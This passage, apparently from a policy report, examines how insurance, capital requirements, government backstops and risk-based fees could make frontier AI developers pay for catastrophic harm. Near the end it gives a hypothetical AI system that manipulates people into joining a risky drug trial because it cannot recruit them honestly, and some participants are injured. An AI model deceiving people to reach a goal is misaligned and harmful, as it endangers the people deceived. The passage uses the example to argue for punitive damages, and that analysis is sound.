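An AI insurer might have to keep covering a developer for months after it stopped trusting it, and it would charge for that risk or refuse to sell the policy. A fixed notice period of 90 days, with no official veto, might be a better compromise. The insurer should also have to tell the agency why it is leaving. If the insurer has found that the developer's test network is insecure, the agency needs that information more urgently than it needs the 90 days' notice.

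A launch company without cover cannot launch. The FAA can also suspend or revoke its licence and impose a fine, which the Congressional Research Service puts at up to $100,000 for each day of a violation. For an AI developer with annual revenue of $60 billion, a year of fines at the maximum rate would total $36.5 million, or about 0.06% of revenue, so losing permission to operate would matter far more.

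A developer is harder to stop than a rocket because its models are already running. If its insurance lapsed, it could immediately stop new training runs, dangerous tests and releases, but switching off a model that hospitals depend on could injure people. The licence could therefore let existing services continue during the notice period, while the old policy still applied, but bar new users and permissions, as it would for a shortfall of capital. If the developer had not found replacement insurance by the end of that period, it would have to shut the services down in an orderly way. A surety bond could pay for the shutdown if the developer had run out of money.

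### Weights that outlast the policy

None of these measures works well once a developer has published a model's weights, because the insurance policy might expire after a year and the model might stay in use for a decade.

The model bill would make a developer strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm that a model's weights cause within five years of their release, including harm from versions that other people have modified. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. A developer that released weights in January 2028 could be liable for harm done in December 2032. A victim who discovered the injury in 2034 could sue until 2040, 12 years after the release.

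The licence could require the developer to buy cover for the whole five years before releasing the weights. The policy would have to be impossible to cancel and pay for harm done in that period, however late the claims arrived. At Trout's estimated rates, a $2 billion policy might cost $160 million a year, so the developer might owe $800 million before the release, perhaps for a model it was giving away. Alternatively, it could put money into a trust and withdraw what remained after the period for claims had ended.

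Launch rules solve the problem by passing later claims to the government. Once the required policy period ends, the government can pay from the first dollar, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The government takes on little risk with a rocket because most of the danger has passed by then. A released AI model may become more dangerous as people add tools to it or remove its safeguards, so the same rule would relieve the insurer when the risk might be growing.

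### American laws and bills against the list

Before passing SB 53, California came closer to making developers pay for disasters with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener said SB 1047 focused more on liability and SB 53 more on transparency. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

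The New York and Illinois laws that AEI describes also rely on disclosure, which would give insurers useful information but does not provide money to compensate victims.

The FRONTIER Act is the most obvious bill in Congress to add an insurance requirement to. The bill has bipartisan support and was introduced in the House in July 2026, succeeding a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Weil writes in AI Frontiers that Congress could connect this verification to insurance with a simple amendment, which implies that the bill does not yet require insurance. Weil has long supported such a requirement and may be optimistic about how simple the amendment would be.

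Naming a sum in the amendment would not be enough, because the licence Weil describes belongs to the verifier, not the developer. If a developer's insurance lapsed, the government could withdraw the verifier's licence, but the developer could keep working. Congress would need to license the developer too, or forbid it to train and release frontier models without insurance.

Some states have tried to use verifiers to reduce developers' liability. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Connecticut has enacted a milder pilot scheme, in which certification by one of up to five verifiers would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A full shield could leave compulsory insurance with little to cover, so a state would have to choose between the two.

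*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader federal bill. It would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether developers would have to show that they could pay for harm.

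The power to block a release would help enforce an insurance requirement if the draft bill made a lack of insurance grounds for blocking. That power would not stop a dangerous training run or internal test. The bill would also override state AI laws, which, depending on its wording, could prevent states from requiring insurance even if Congress required none.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would also let the government block releases. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes mandatory testing and regular reviews by independent evaluators, but no duty to insure. The government could act when a model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, so an expired insurance policy would not be sufficient grounds.

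The Future of Life Institute's bill relies on lawsuits, including class actions, and on civil penalties that state attorneys general could seek. The bill would make developers easier to hold liable, but the institute's summary lists no requirement for insurance, capital or a bond. A judgment-proof developer could therefore still leave most of the damages unpaid.

The Trump administration has favoured existing liability law over new rules. Eastland reports that on October 9, 2026 the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough to support this approach. An insurance requirement would fit the administration's preference for liability,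 but it would be a new rule.

Federal bills that have not become law when a new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, its supporters could write a financial requirement into the new version without needing an amendment.

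## How much of a catastrophe available money could cover

A developer can meet the sum its licence requires only if someone has that much money to commit. Insurers currently offer frontier developers a few hundred million dollars of cover. The richest developers have assets worth hundreds of billions, and the worst disasters that experts describe would cost trillions.

### Insurance on sale today

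OpenAI has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Businesses that use AI can buy specialist policies, but these pay at most $25–50 million per customer. A large American company can buy several billion dollars of property or cargo insurance. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers do not yet have enough capacity (money they are willing to put at risk) for the companies that provide frontier models.

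These sums are small even compared with what a developer can pay to settle an ordinary lawsuit. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, and OpenAI's reported insurance would cover a fifth of that amount.

Many businesses may also have AI cover that their insurers never planned to give. Older cyber and professional liability policies often neither include nor exclude harm done by AI agents. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies in March 2026. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point out that AIUC, which led the work, would gain from demand for specialist AI cover. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much insurers would pay.

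Silent cover would pay for little of the damage in a catastrophe. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, but Trout expects almost all existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. In Trout's example, a data breach affects 100,000 people and leads to 50 lawsuits, but a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim pays $5 million in total.

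Insurers are also preparing to remove silent cover. State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could refuse a claim even if the customer had not used AI. But insurers may not use the exclusions they obtain. AIG has secured one and says it has no current plans to use it.

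CSIS also reproduces a grid of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Employment insurance, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall.

Trout and colleagues think that by 2030 a large business could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover, if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. This forecast applies to companies that use frontier models or build products on them, and excludes catastrophes caused by the models themselves.

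### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, applied them to generative AI. The first five criteria in the table are actuarial (they concern the losses themselves), the next two concern the market, and the last two concern society and the law.

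| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer could survive | Faulty code could disrupt services across the economy |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and reputational damage can make incidents very expensive |
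| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the risk | Little data now, though enough is likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small businesses most |
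| Acceptable limits | Policies that pay enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some cover could protect makers of harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law on what insurers may cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues grade each criterion green, yellow or red, with red meaning that the risk does not fit traditional insurance. All the red grades are among the five actuarial criteria. CSIS counts three red grades. Its summary and main text both list maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but the third is loss frequency in the summary and average loss in the main text.

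Average loss is the more plausible of the two, since Jia and colleagues expect data on frequency to improve. CSIS also gives a good reason for it. Losses from false content produced by AI systems have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline whose chatbot misled a passenger, to $25 million, for an engineering firm that fell for a faked video call. An average of such different losses is little help to an insurer in setting a price. Jia and colleagues call the grades subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

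The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about insuring AI is exaggerated. Insurance history gives this view some support. Insurers also struggled at first with electricity and the internet, and the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered little and had very low limits. The cyber insurance market then grew as insurers gained experience.

The view is also convincing for everyday AI errors. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of six criteria and finds that hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, meets all of them. But the risk that one widely used model fails everywhere at once fails three of them because the losses are not independent, the worst case has no clear limit, and customers would not pay the premium insurers would need. The paper examined 26 insurance products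 and exclusions and found none that publicly covers such a failure across many policyholders.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance normally works because few policyholders have claims in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses a $1 million policy each, and each business has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. It therefore needs about $30 million of capital beyond the money for expected claims.

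Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on one AI model, and a fault in the model triggers every policy at once. If the fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, expected claims are still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault happens, so it needs $9.9 billion of capital on top of its expected claims.

If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each policy must cost about $10,200 when the losses are independent and about $89,200 when they all happen together. A business whose average loss is $10,000 a year is unlikely to pay $89,200 to insure against it. Leung and colleagues therefore conclude that the premium would be unaffordable, and it would remain so even if insurers knew the exact probability of a fault.

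Insurers can spread hurricane risk by selling policies in many regions, but a fault in a popular AI model could affect customers in all of them at once. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues estimate the American losses at tens of billions of dollars.

Developers' contracts would push much of this loss onto customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what a customer can recover to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. If 10,000 customers each paid $100,000 a year and a faulty model cost each of them $5 million, they would lose $50 billion but could recover at most $1 billion from the developer. The customers and any insurers covering them would bear the rest.

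These contracts do not bind outsiders, so if the fault injures patients at thousands of hospitals, the patients can still sue the developer. The hospitals may be easier to sue, though, because showing who provided the treatment is simpler than showing what went wrong inside a model.

### The limits of the insurance industry

Even companies with familiar risks can buy only so much insurance. The largest property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, pay up to a few billion dollars each. Trout estimates that some companies combine policies to reach the low tens of billions, but that none has more than $20 billion of cover. That $20 billion is 67 times the cover OpenAI reportedly has.

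American property and casualty insurers together have far more money than this. Their surplus, which is what remains of their assets after they set aside money for known and expected obligations, was about $1.1 trillion in 2023. But that surplus backs every home, car and business they insure. Trout estimates that they provide $30–45 trillion of cover in all, so they have only two to four cents of surplus for each dollar of cover. This is usually enough because few policyholders claim the full amount in the same year.

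Insurers would not let one AI disaster use up the industry's whole surplus, and regulators would intervene long before it did. If the industry committed a tenth of its surplus to AI, that would provide $110 billion. Trout and colleagues put the limit of private markets at roughly $50 billion and think even losses in the low tens of billions would strain those markets.

A disaster could also shrink the surplus while claims were arriving, because insurers invest part of their money in shares. Companies linked to AI have produced about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT was released. If investors suddenly lost confidence in AI, even insurers that had never sold an AI policy would lose money.

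### What developers could pay themselves

In 2025 Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion. At the end of June 2025, shareholders' equity was about $363 billion at Alphabet, $343 billion at Microsoft, $334 billion at Amazon and $195 billion at Meta, so these four clearly could. Trout thought the start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors provided more money.

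Anthropic has since become much richer. On October 26, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. That could cover Trout's $20 billion bill more than six times.

But Anthropic did not raise this money to compensate victims, and it has already committed to spend heavily. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune reported that a November version of the filing listed about $895 billion of spending commitments in total. In the third quarter Anthropic earned $17 billion in revenue but had an operating loss of $567 million, so it would have to pay a large claim mainly from its reserves. Those reserves could shrink quickly if revenue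 did not keep pace with spending.

Suppliers could also compete with victims for money. Suppose a developer with $131 billion causes $500 billion of harm and goes bankrupt. The victims would recover 26% of their losses if they were the only creditors, but 19% if suppliers also claimed $200 billion for cancelled contracts and ranked equally with them. The suppliers might claim less, since they could sell the computing power to someone else and some contracts are easy to end. For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, but either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

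OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 but has not published similar accounts. Its shares will probably not go on sale to the public until 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. An agency that set a financial requirement now would need the power to see private companies' accounts.

A rich owner's money may not be available to victims either, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. Trout thought Elon Musk's company xAI could probably cope with a $20 billion bill, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. But victims could rely on that fortune only if Musk had guaranteed xAI's debts in advance. Otherwise, he could choose to rescue the company or let it fail.

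### What disasters have cost

When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, American law required offshore operators to prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the spill they might cause. BP, the well's main owner, later put its own bill at about $65 billion, including clean-up, fines and compensation, and the highest requirement was 0.23% of that.

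BP could pay because it had about $100 billion of shareholders' equity before the spill and kept earning money from oil fields elsewhere. It suspended its dividend, sold assets and committed $20 billion to a compensation fund. It also waived a $75 million legal cap on its liability for economic damage. If a small company with only the required cover had owned the well, it would have paid victims almost nothing.

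When the Fukushima nuclear disaster began in March 2011, Japanese law required the operator, TEPCO, to have ¥120 billion available for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. The disaster eventually cost roughly $200 billion, so the required sum covered about 0.75% of it. Japan put no limit on TEPCO's liability, but this did not give the company more money, and the government took control of it in 2012.

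A pandemic would cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly half from lost output and half from death and illness. Trout and colleagues put the cost at about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. No company was liable for COVID-19, but the losses might be on a similar scale if someone used AI to create a dangerous virus.

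Another way to estimate the cost of such an attack is to put a value on the lives lost. The US Department of Transportation values each life at $13.7 million in 2024 prices, based on what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, one million deaths would cost $13.7 trillion. The FAA's much older figure of $3 million per casualty would give $3 trillion.

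A developer might owe less than these sums in court, because courts usually base damages for a death on lost earnings and the family's other losses rather than on the official value of a life.

The table shows the percentage of losses that the available money could cover, assuming all of it goes to the victims of a single disaster. The $500 billion column represents the disaster in the opening example.

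| Money available | Deepwater Horizon, $65 billion | Fukushima, $200 billion | Opening example, $500 billion | One million deaths, $13.7 trillion | COVID-19, $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that US law required of an offshore operator, $150 million | 0.23% | – | – | – | – |
| Sum that Japan required for Fukushima, $1.5 billion | – | 0.75% | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's reported cover, $300 million | 0.46% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
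| Trout's ceiling for one company's insurance, $20 billion | 31% | 10% | 4% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| Anthropic's money on hand, $131 billion | Over 100% | 66% | 26% | 0.96% | 0.82% |
| Alphabet's equity in mid-2025, $363 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% | 73% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers, $1.1 trillion | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% | 8% | 6.9% |

OpenAI's reported cover would pay about the same tiny share of the cost of these disasters as the earlier laws required. Developers' own assets could pay much more, as BP's did, but only up to a few hundred billion dollars.

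Only part of a disaster's cost becomes legal claims. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and damaged property account for $56 billion. Most of the rest was economic activity that people and businesses abandoned out of fear. They also warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce American output by several trillion dollars over five years, though this is a scenario rather than a forecast. In that scenario, a developer could pay every successful claim and others would still bear most of the cost.

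### Why market value is a poor guide

Investors value the leading developers at far more than the money those companies hold. Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion in June 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. That is about five times a $200 billion bill, so the company looks able to pay one.

Suppose a developer valued at $1 trillion has $131 billion in cash, with no debts or other assets it could sell. The other $869 billion is what investors expect its future business to be worth. To pay a $200 billion bill, the developer would have to raise $69 billion by selling new shares or borrowing. Investors would provide the money only if they thought the future business was still worth at least that much, so the business could lose up to 92% of its $869 billion value and the developer could still pay. For a $500 billion bill,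 the developer would have to raise $369 billion, and the business could lose only 58% of its value.

BP's share price fell by more than half in about ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, although people still needed oil. An AI developer could lose more of its value, because customers might stop using its models and the government might forbid it to operate or train new ones. Investors would also hesitate to buy shares while the total bill was unknown, so the company might be unable to raise money even if its business later recovered.

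### Who has $200 billion at stake

In the opening example, a firm needed to have $200 billion at stake before it would spend $200 million a year to cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon each had more than $200 billion of equity in their accounts in mid-2025. Meta had $195 billion and has probably passed $200 billion since. Anthropic's $131 billion is too little under strict liability. It would be enough under negligence, where the threshold was $100 billion, if a court treated the precaution as part of reasonable care. Small developers have too little under either rule.

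Market value is a better measure of shareholders' incentive to take precautions, even though it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. A precaution is worthwhile to shareholders if it protects them from a large enough loss, whether or not victims receive the money. If a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, cutting its annual probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves shareholders an average of $1 billion a year, so it would be worth spending $200 million to do so. Even if only one disaster in four destroyed the company, the saving would be $250 million, which still exceeds the cost.

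Anthropic easily passes by this measure, and so does OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. This supports Trout's conclusion that a shortage of assets is not the main reason the largest developers might take too little care. It also weakens the case for using capital requirements to make those companies more careful, because their shareholders already have more than $200 billion to lose.

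The case for these requirements remains, because some precautions cost more. A developer would need $2 trillion at stake, about twice Anthropic's valuation, to have a financial reason to take a precaution that cost $2 billion a year for the same reduction in risk. Delaying a new model by a few months could easily cost a leading developer $2 billion. A fall in the developer's market value also doesn't compensate victims, who need money that is still available after the disaster.

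### From full cover to almost none

Insurance could fully cover losses of up to about $300 million if other developers could buy as much as OpenAI reportedly has. This would be enough for a serious cyberattack on a few companies, or a fault that injured a few dozen people. A small developer might be able to buy only $50 million of insurance and have little money of its own, so its victims could go unpaid after a much smaller accident.

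Losses between $300 million and about $20 billion exceed the insurance now on sale, but the richest developers could pay them from their own funds. Smaller companies would need new cover, which a law would have to create. An insurance market with as much capacity as the one for airlines might eventually provide that cover, and a first AI catastrophe bond would add at most about $500 million.

For losses between $20 billion and $100 billion, whether the full amount could be paid would depend almost entirely on which company caused the disaster. Alphabet or Anthropic could probably pay, though Anthropic might have to cut much of its spending on computing power. A developer with $12 billion of assets and $300 million of insurance could pay at most 12% of a $100 billion loss.

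In a catastrophe causing between $100 billion and $1 trillion in losses, victims could expect to recover only part of their losses from most developers. On paper, Alphabet's equity would have covered 73% of a $500 billion loss, but much of it was in data centres and other assets that would be hard to sell at full price after a disaster. Insurance at Trout's maximum of $20 billion would cover only another 4%.

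Private money could cover hardly any of a loss above $1 trillion. If Alphabet caused a disaster that killed one million people, and contributed all $363 billion of its equity and $20 billion of insurance, it would pay less than 3% of the $13.7 trillion cost.

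## Who pays for losses above the limit

When a disaster costs more than the developer, its insurers and its rivals can pay, victims either bear the loss or turn to the government. Trout points out that no government can credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster, or to let a critical industry collapse. AI may already be such an industry, since Trout and colleagues describe investment in it as a primary driver of American economic growth.

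People take less care when they expect to be rescued, an effect economists call charity hazard. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer's shareholders $200 billion, just enough to justify the $200 million precaution in the opening example. If they expect the government to cover their losses in half of such disasters, even though it has not promised to, they stand to lose only $100 billion on average. The precaution then saves them only $100 million a year, less than it costs, so they drop it.

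Public relief that goes only to victims does less to make the developer careless, because the developer still loses everything it has. But it can make potential victims less careful. For example, a hospital that expects public money after an AI failure has less reason to pay for a backup system.

Since taxpayers carry the risk of losses above the limit anyway, the state could set out in advance what it will pay and ask for something in return. It could also charge developers for that risk every year, or make them pay when a smaller accident reveals it.

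### How American terrorism insurance shares a loss

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost insurers more than $50 billion in current dollars (Webel, 2022, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*). Reinsurers bore the heaviest losses and largely stopped covering terrorism, and the insurers they covered soon did the same. Some building projects and property sales could not go ahead without this cover, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act makes insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to share the losses.

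Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, split equally among five insurers that each collect $10 billion a year in eligible premiums. The table applies the terms in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) and Webel's account of how the government gets its money back.

| Step | Rule | In this example |
|---|---|---|
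| Certification | The treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism that caused more than $5 million in losses | Met |
| Trigger | Insured losses for the year pass $200 million | Met |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays an amount equal to 20% of its previous year's eligible premiums | Insurers pay $10 billion |
| Sharing | The government pays 80% of the remaining losses | Government pays $16 billion, insurers $4 billion |
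| Recoupment | The Treasury adds a surcharge to business insurance policies until it has recovered 140% of what it paid | Policyholders pay $22.4 billion |

The Treasury must recover the full 140% only if insured losses stay below a threshold, which was $42.7 billion in 2022. Above the threshold, the amount it must recover shrinks, and after the largest attacks recovery is optional. The government therefore gets its money back after a medium-sized attack but may have to bear some or all of its share of the losses after a huge one.

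Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). An attack that caused $150 billion of insured losses would leave policyholders $50 billion short. Weil writes in AI Frontiers that Congress could set the cap to match the danger. A higher cap would help victims of an AI disaster, but taxpayers would carry most of the extra risk.

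The programme has never paid out. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 did not reach even the $5 million threshold for certification. An AI backstop might be as hard to end as this programme, which Congress meant to last three years but has extended four times. The Congressional Research Service (2026) sees little progress towards a private replacement. The programme now expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted in September to continue it until 2034, but its bill differs from the one the House passed in June (Hemenway, 2026: *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

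The existing programme would do little for the victims of an AI accident. It covers a cyberattack only if the treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism, and it excludes professional liability insurance, one of the types of policy that now face AI claims.

### What happens when the guarantee is free

Insurers pay the government no premium for this protection against terrorism losses, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. Webel puts the premiums that insurers have collected for terrorism cover at $51.9 billion over the life of the programme. Trout and colleagues call the government's protection a "straight subsidy". That description fits the largest attacks but is too strong for medium-sized ones, because policyholders would repay more than the government spent.

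The terms also give insurers a reason to take on too much risk in one place. Once an insurer's losses exceed its deductible, it pays only 20 cents of each further dollar, so it has less reason to worry about insuring many buildings on the same street. Under a similar AI programme, an insurer could sell policies to thousands of businesses that rely on one model and leave the government to pay most of the losses if the model failed.

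Trout cites a 2011 study that compared the American programme with those of other developed countries and found evidence of this moral hazard among insurers. The surcharge does not correct it, because policyholders across the industry pay it whether or not their own insurer was reckless. An AI backstop that recovered its costs in the same way would charge businesses that had no part in a developer's mistake.

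Trout also credits the programme with bringing private insurers back into the market, as intended. About 78% of business policyholders bought terrorism cover in 2019. If the government would have rescued victims anyway, a backstop that persuades insurers to bear the first losses can leave taxpayers better off than an unspoken promise of rescue.

Britain charges for its guarantee. Insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign had driven reinsurers out of the market. Its members pay premiums into a fund, and Pool Re pays the Treasury to guarantee that fund, so taxpayers receive some income even before a disaster occurs. CSIS notes that Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyberterrorism in 2018, so a backstop created for bombings can be extended to a digital threat.

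But a fee encourages care only if it falls when the developer reduces the risk. In the layered system described earlier, the government bore $39.5 billion of a $60 billion AI disaster. If that disaster had a 0.2% chance each year, the guarantee would cost the government an average of $79 million a year. A flat fee of that amount would cover the expected cost but give the developer no reason to reduce the risk. To encourage care, the fee would have to fall to $39.5 million if the developer halved the chance of disaster.

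### Preparing an AI backstop in stages

In the CSIS report, Allen wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI that would apply only after the industry's own money runs out, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear accidents. Insurers and developers would then lose money in every disaster, so they would have a reason to prevent one.

Allen would start with a national database of AI incidents and a survey of which AI losses insurers refuse to cover. Without these, Congress could not tell how large a backstop should be or whether the market needed one. The law would also have to specify which kinds of model failure count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Allen points to the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether a war exclusion let its insurers refuse about $1.4 billion in claims from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The parties settled in January 2024,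 a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

A government backstop can make developers and insurers less careful from the day Congress passes it, and the public bears the added risk even in years without a disaster. Allen argues that the backstop would cost nothing if AI proves insurable after all, because it would never pay out, but that is true only of government spending.

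Trout and colleagues suggest that in return for a backstop, the government could set security requirements and disclosure rules as well as require contributions to a public fund. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, results that no private evaluator could produce. These terms are useful, but many insurers and brokers contributed to their report, and they would gain from a backstop because it would make AI cover safer to sell.

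In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether the public should underwrite a private technology at all. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines because vaccination protects everyone, and public backing for nuclear power can be defended because it supplies clean energy. Tran thinks the public benefit is less clear for some uses of AI. This objection is stronger against a free guarantee than against one that developers pay for in full.

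### A fee that works even if nobody can pay

Trout proposed such a charge in 2024. The state would insure developers in place of private insurers, so that it could set each developer's incentives itself. Any developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would have to join the scheme and pay a fee based on the harm the run might cause.

The fee for each type of disaster would be

p × H,

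where p is its probability and H is the harm it would do. Take the developer in the opening example, which has $50 billion and a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm. It would pay $1 billion a year. The $200 million precaution would halve the probability and cut the fee to $500 million, so the developer would take it. Without the fee, it saved only $50 million a year by taking the precaution and declined.

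The developer now behaves as though it had $500 billion to lose. Its actual wealth no longer matters, because it pays the fee every year, before any disaster. The fee is in effect a tax on risk, like a tax on pollution. It would encourage care even against disasters that no insurer or state could pay for afterward, such as one that destroyed the courts, bankrupted the government or killed everyone.

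Trout would spend the fees on public programmes, including safety research, so the government would have to find other money to compensate victims unless it kept part of the revenue in a fund.

Trout suggests funding research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, of which the government would provide $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the project would receive $4 million and no public money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which no developer has enough reason to fund alone. However, a developer could cheat by splitting its own $4 million among four apparently independent donors, which would draw $12 million of public money to its project.

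### Asking experts for the price

A government agency would estimate the harm from each disaster, and experts surveyed each year would estimate its probability. The experts would include developers' employees, who know the most about their models but want a low fee.

Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The payment is higher for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a planned training run has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The typical expert predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes earn a bonus, and those who said no are paid less because 60% gave that answer when the group expected 75%.

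This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the run is dangerous expects that view to be more common than the group predicts, so they expect to earn the most by stating it. The reasoning holds only if most of the others are also honest. Trout would therefore fine anyone who colluded, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

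The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to play down one another's risks, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to raise its rivals' fees. The same temptation might lead them to exaggerate their rivals' risks, which is another reason to rely mainly on outsiders.

One clear advantage of the survey over inspection is that a developer could reveal how dangerous it thinks a model is without revealing the secrets behind that judgement. But honest answers can still be wrong, and no record of past disasters could show which estimate is right. For a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million a year if the experts put the chance at 0.001%, and $1 billion if they put it at 0.01%.

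The harm is just as hard to price. If the agency valued 340 million American lives at the official $13.7 million each, a 0.001% yearly chance of all of them dying would mean a fee of about $47 billion. That is more than three-quarters of the revenue of a developer that earns $60 billion a year.

The questions would also have to cover each developer's practices. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Yet Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. A fee based on compute alone would have the same flaw. The state would take over the developer's liability without giving it a reason to take any precaution other than training smaller models.

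### Damages for a near miss

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts collect the money after a smaller accident through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's losses. Courts would award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far worse. The extra damages would charge for that larger risk.

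Suppose a developer has a 0.001% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

0.00001 × $10 trillion = $100 million a year.

If there is a 1% chance each year of a warning event that leads to a successful lawsuit, each event should carry

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

in extra damages. The developer then expects to pay $100 million a year on average, the same as under Trout's fee, but in rare and very large instalments.

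The size of the award depends on how often warnings happen:

| Warning events per catastrophe | Yearly chance of a warning | Extra damages for each |
|---|---|---|
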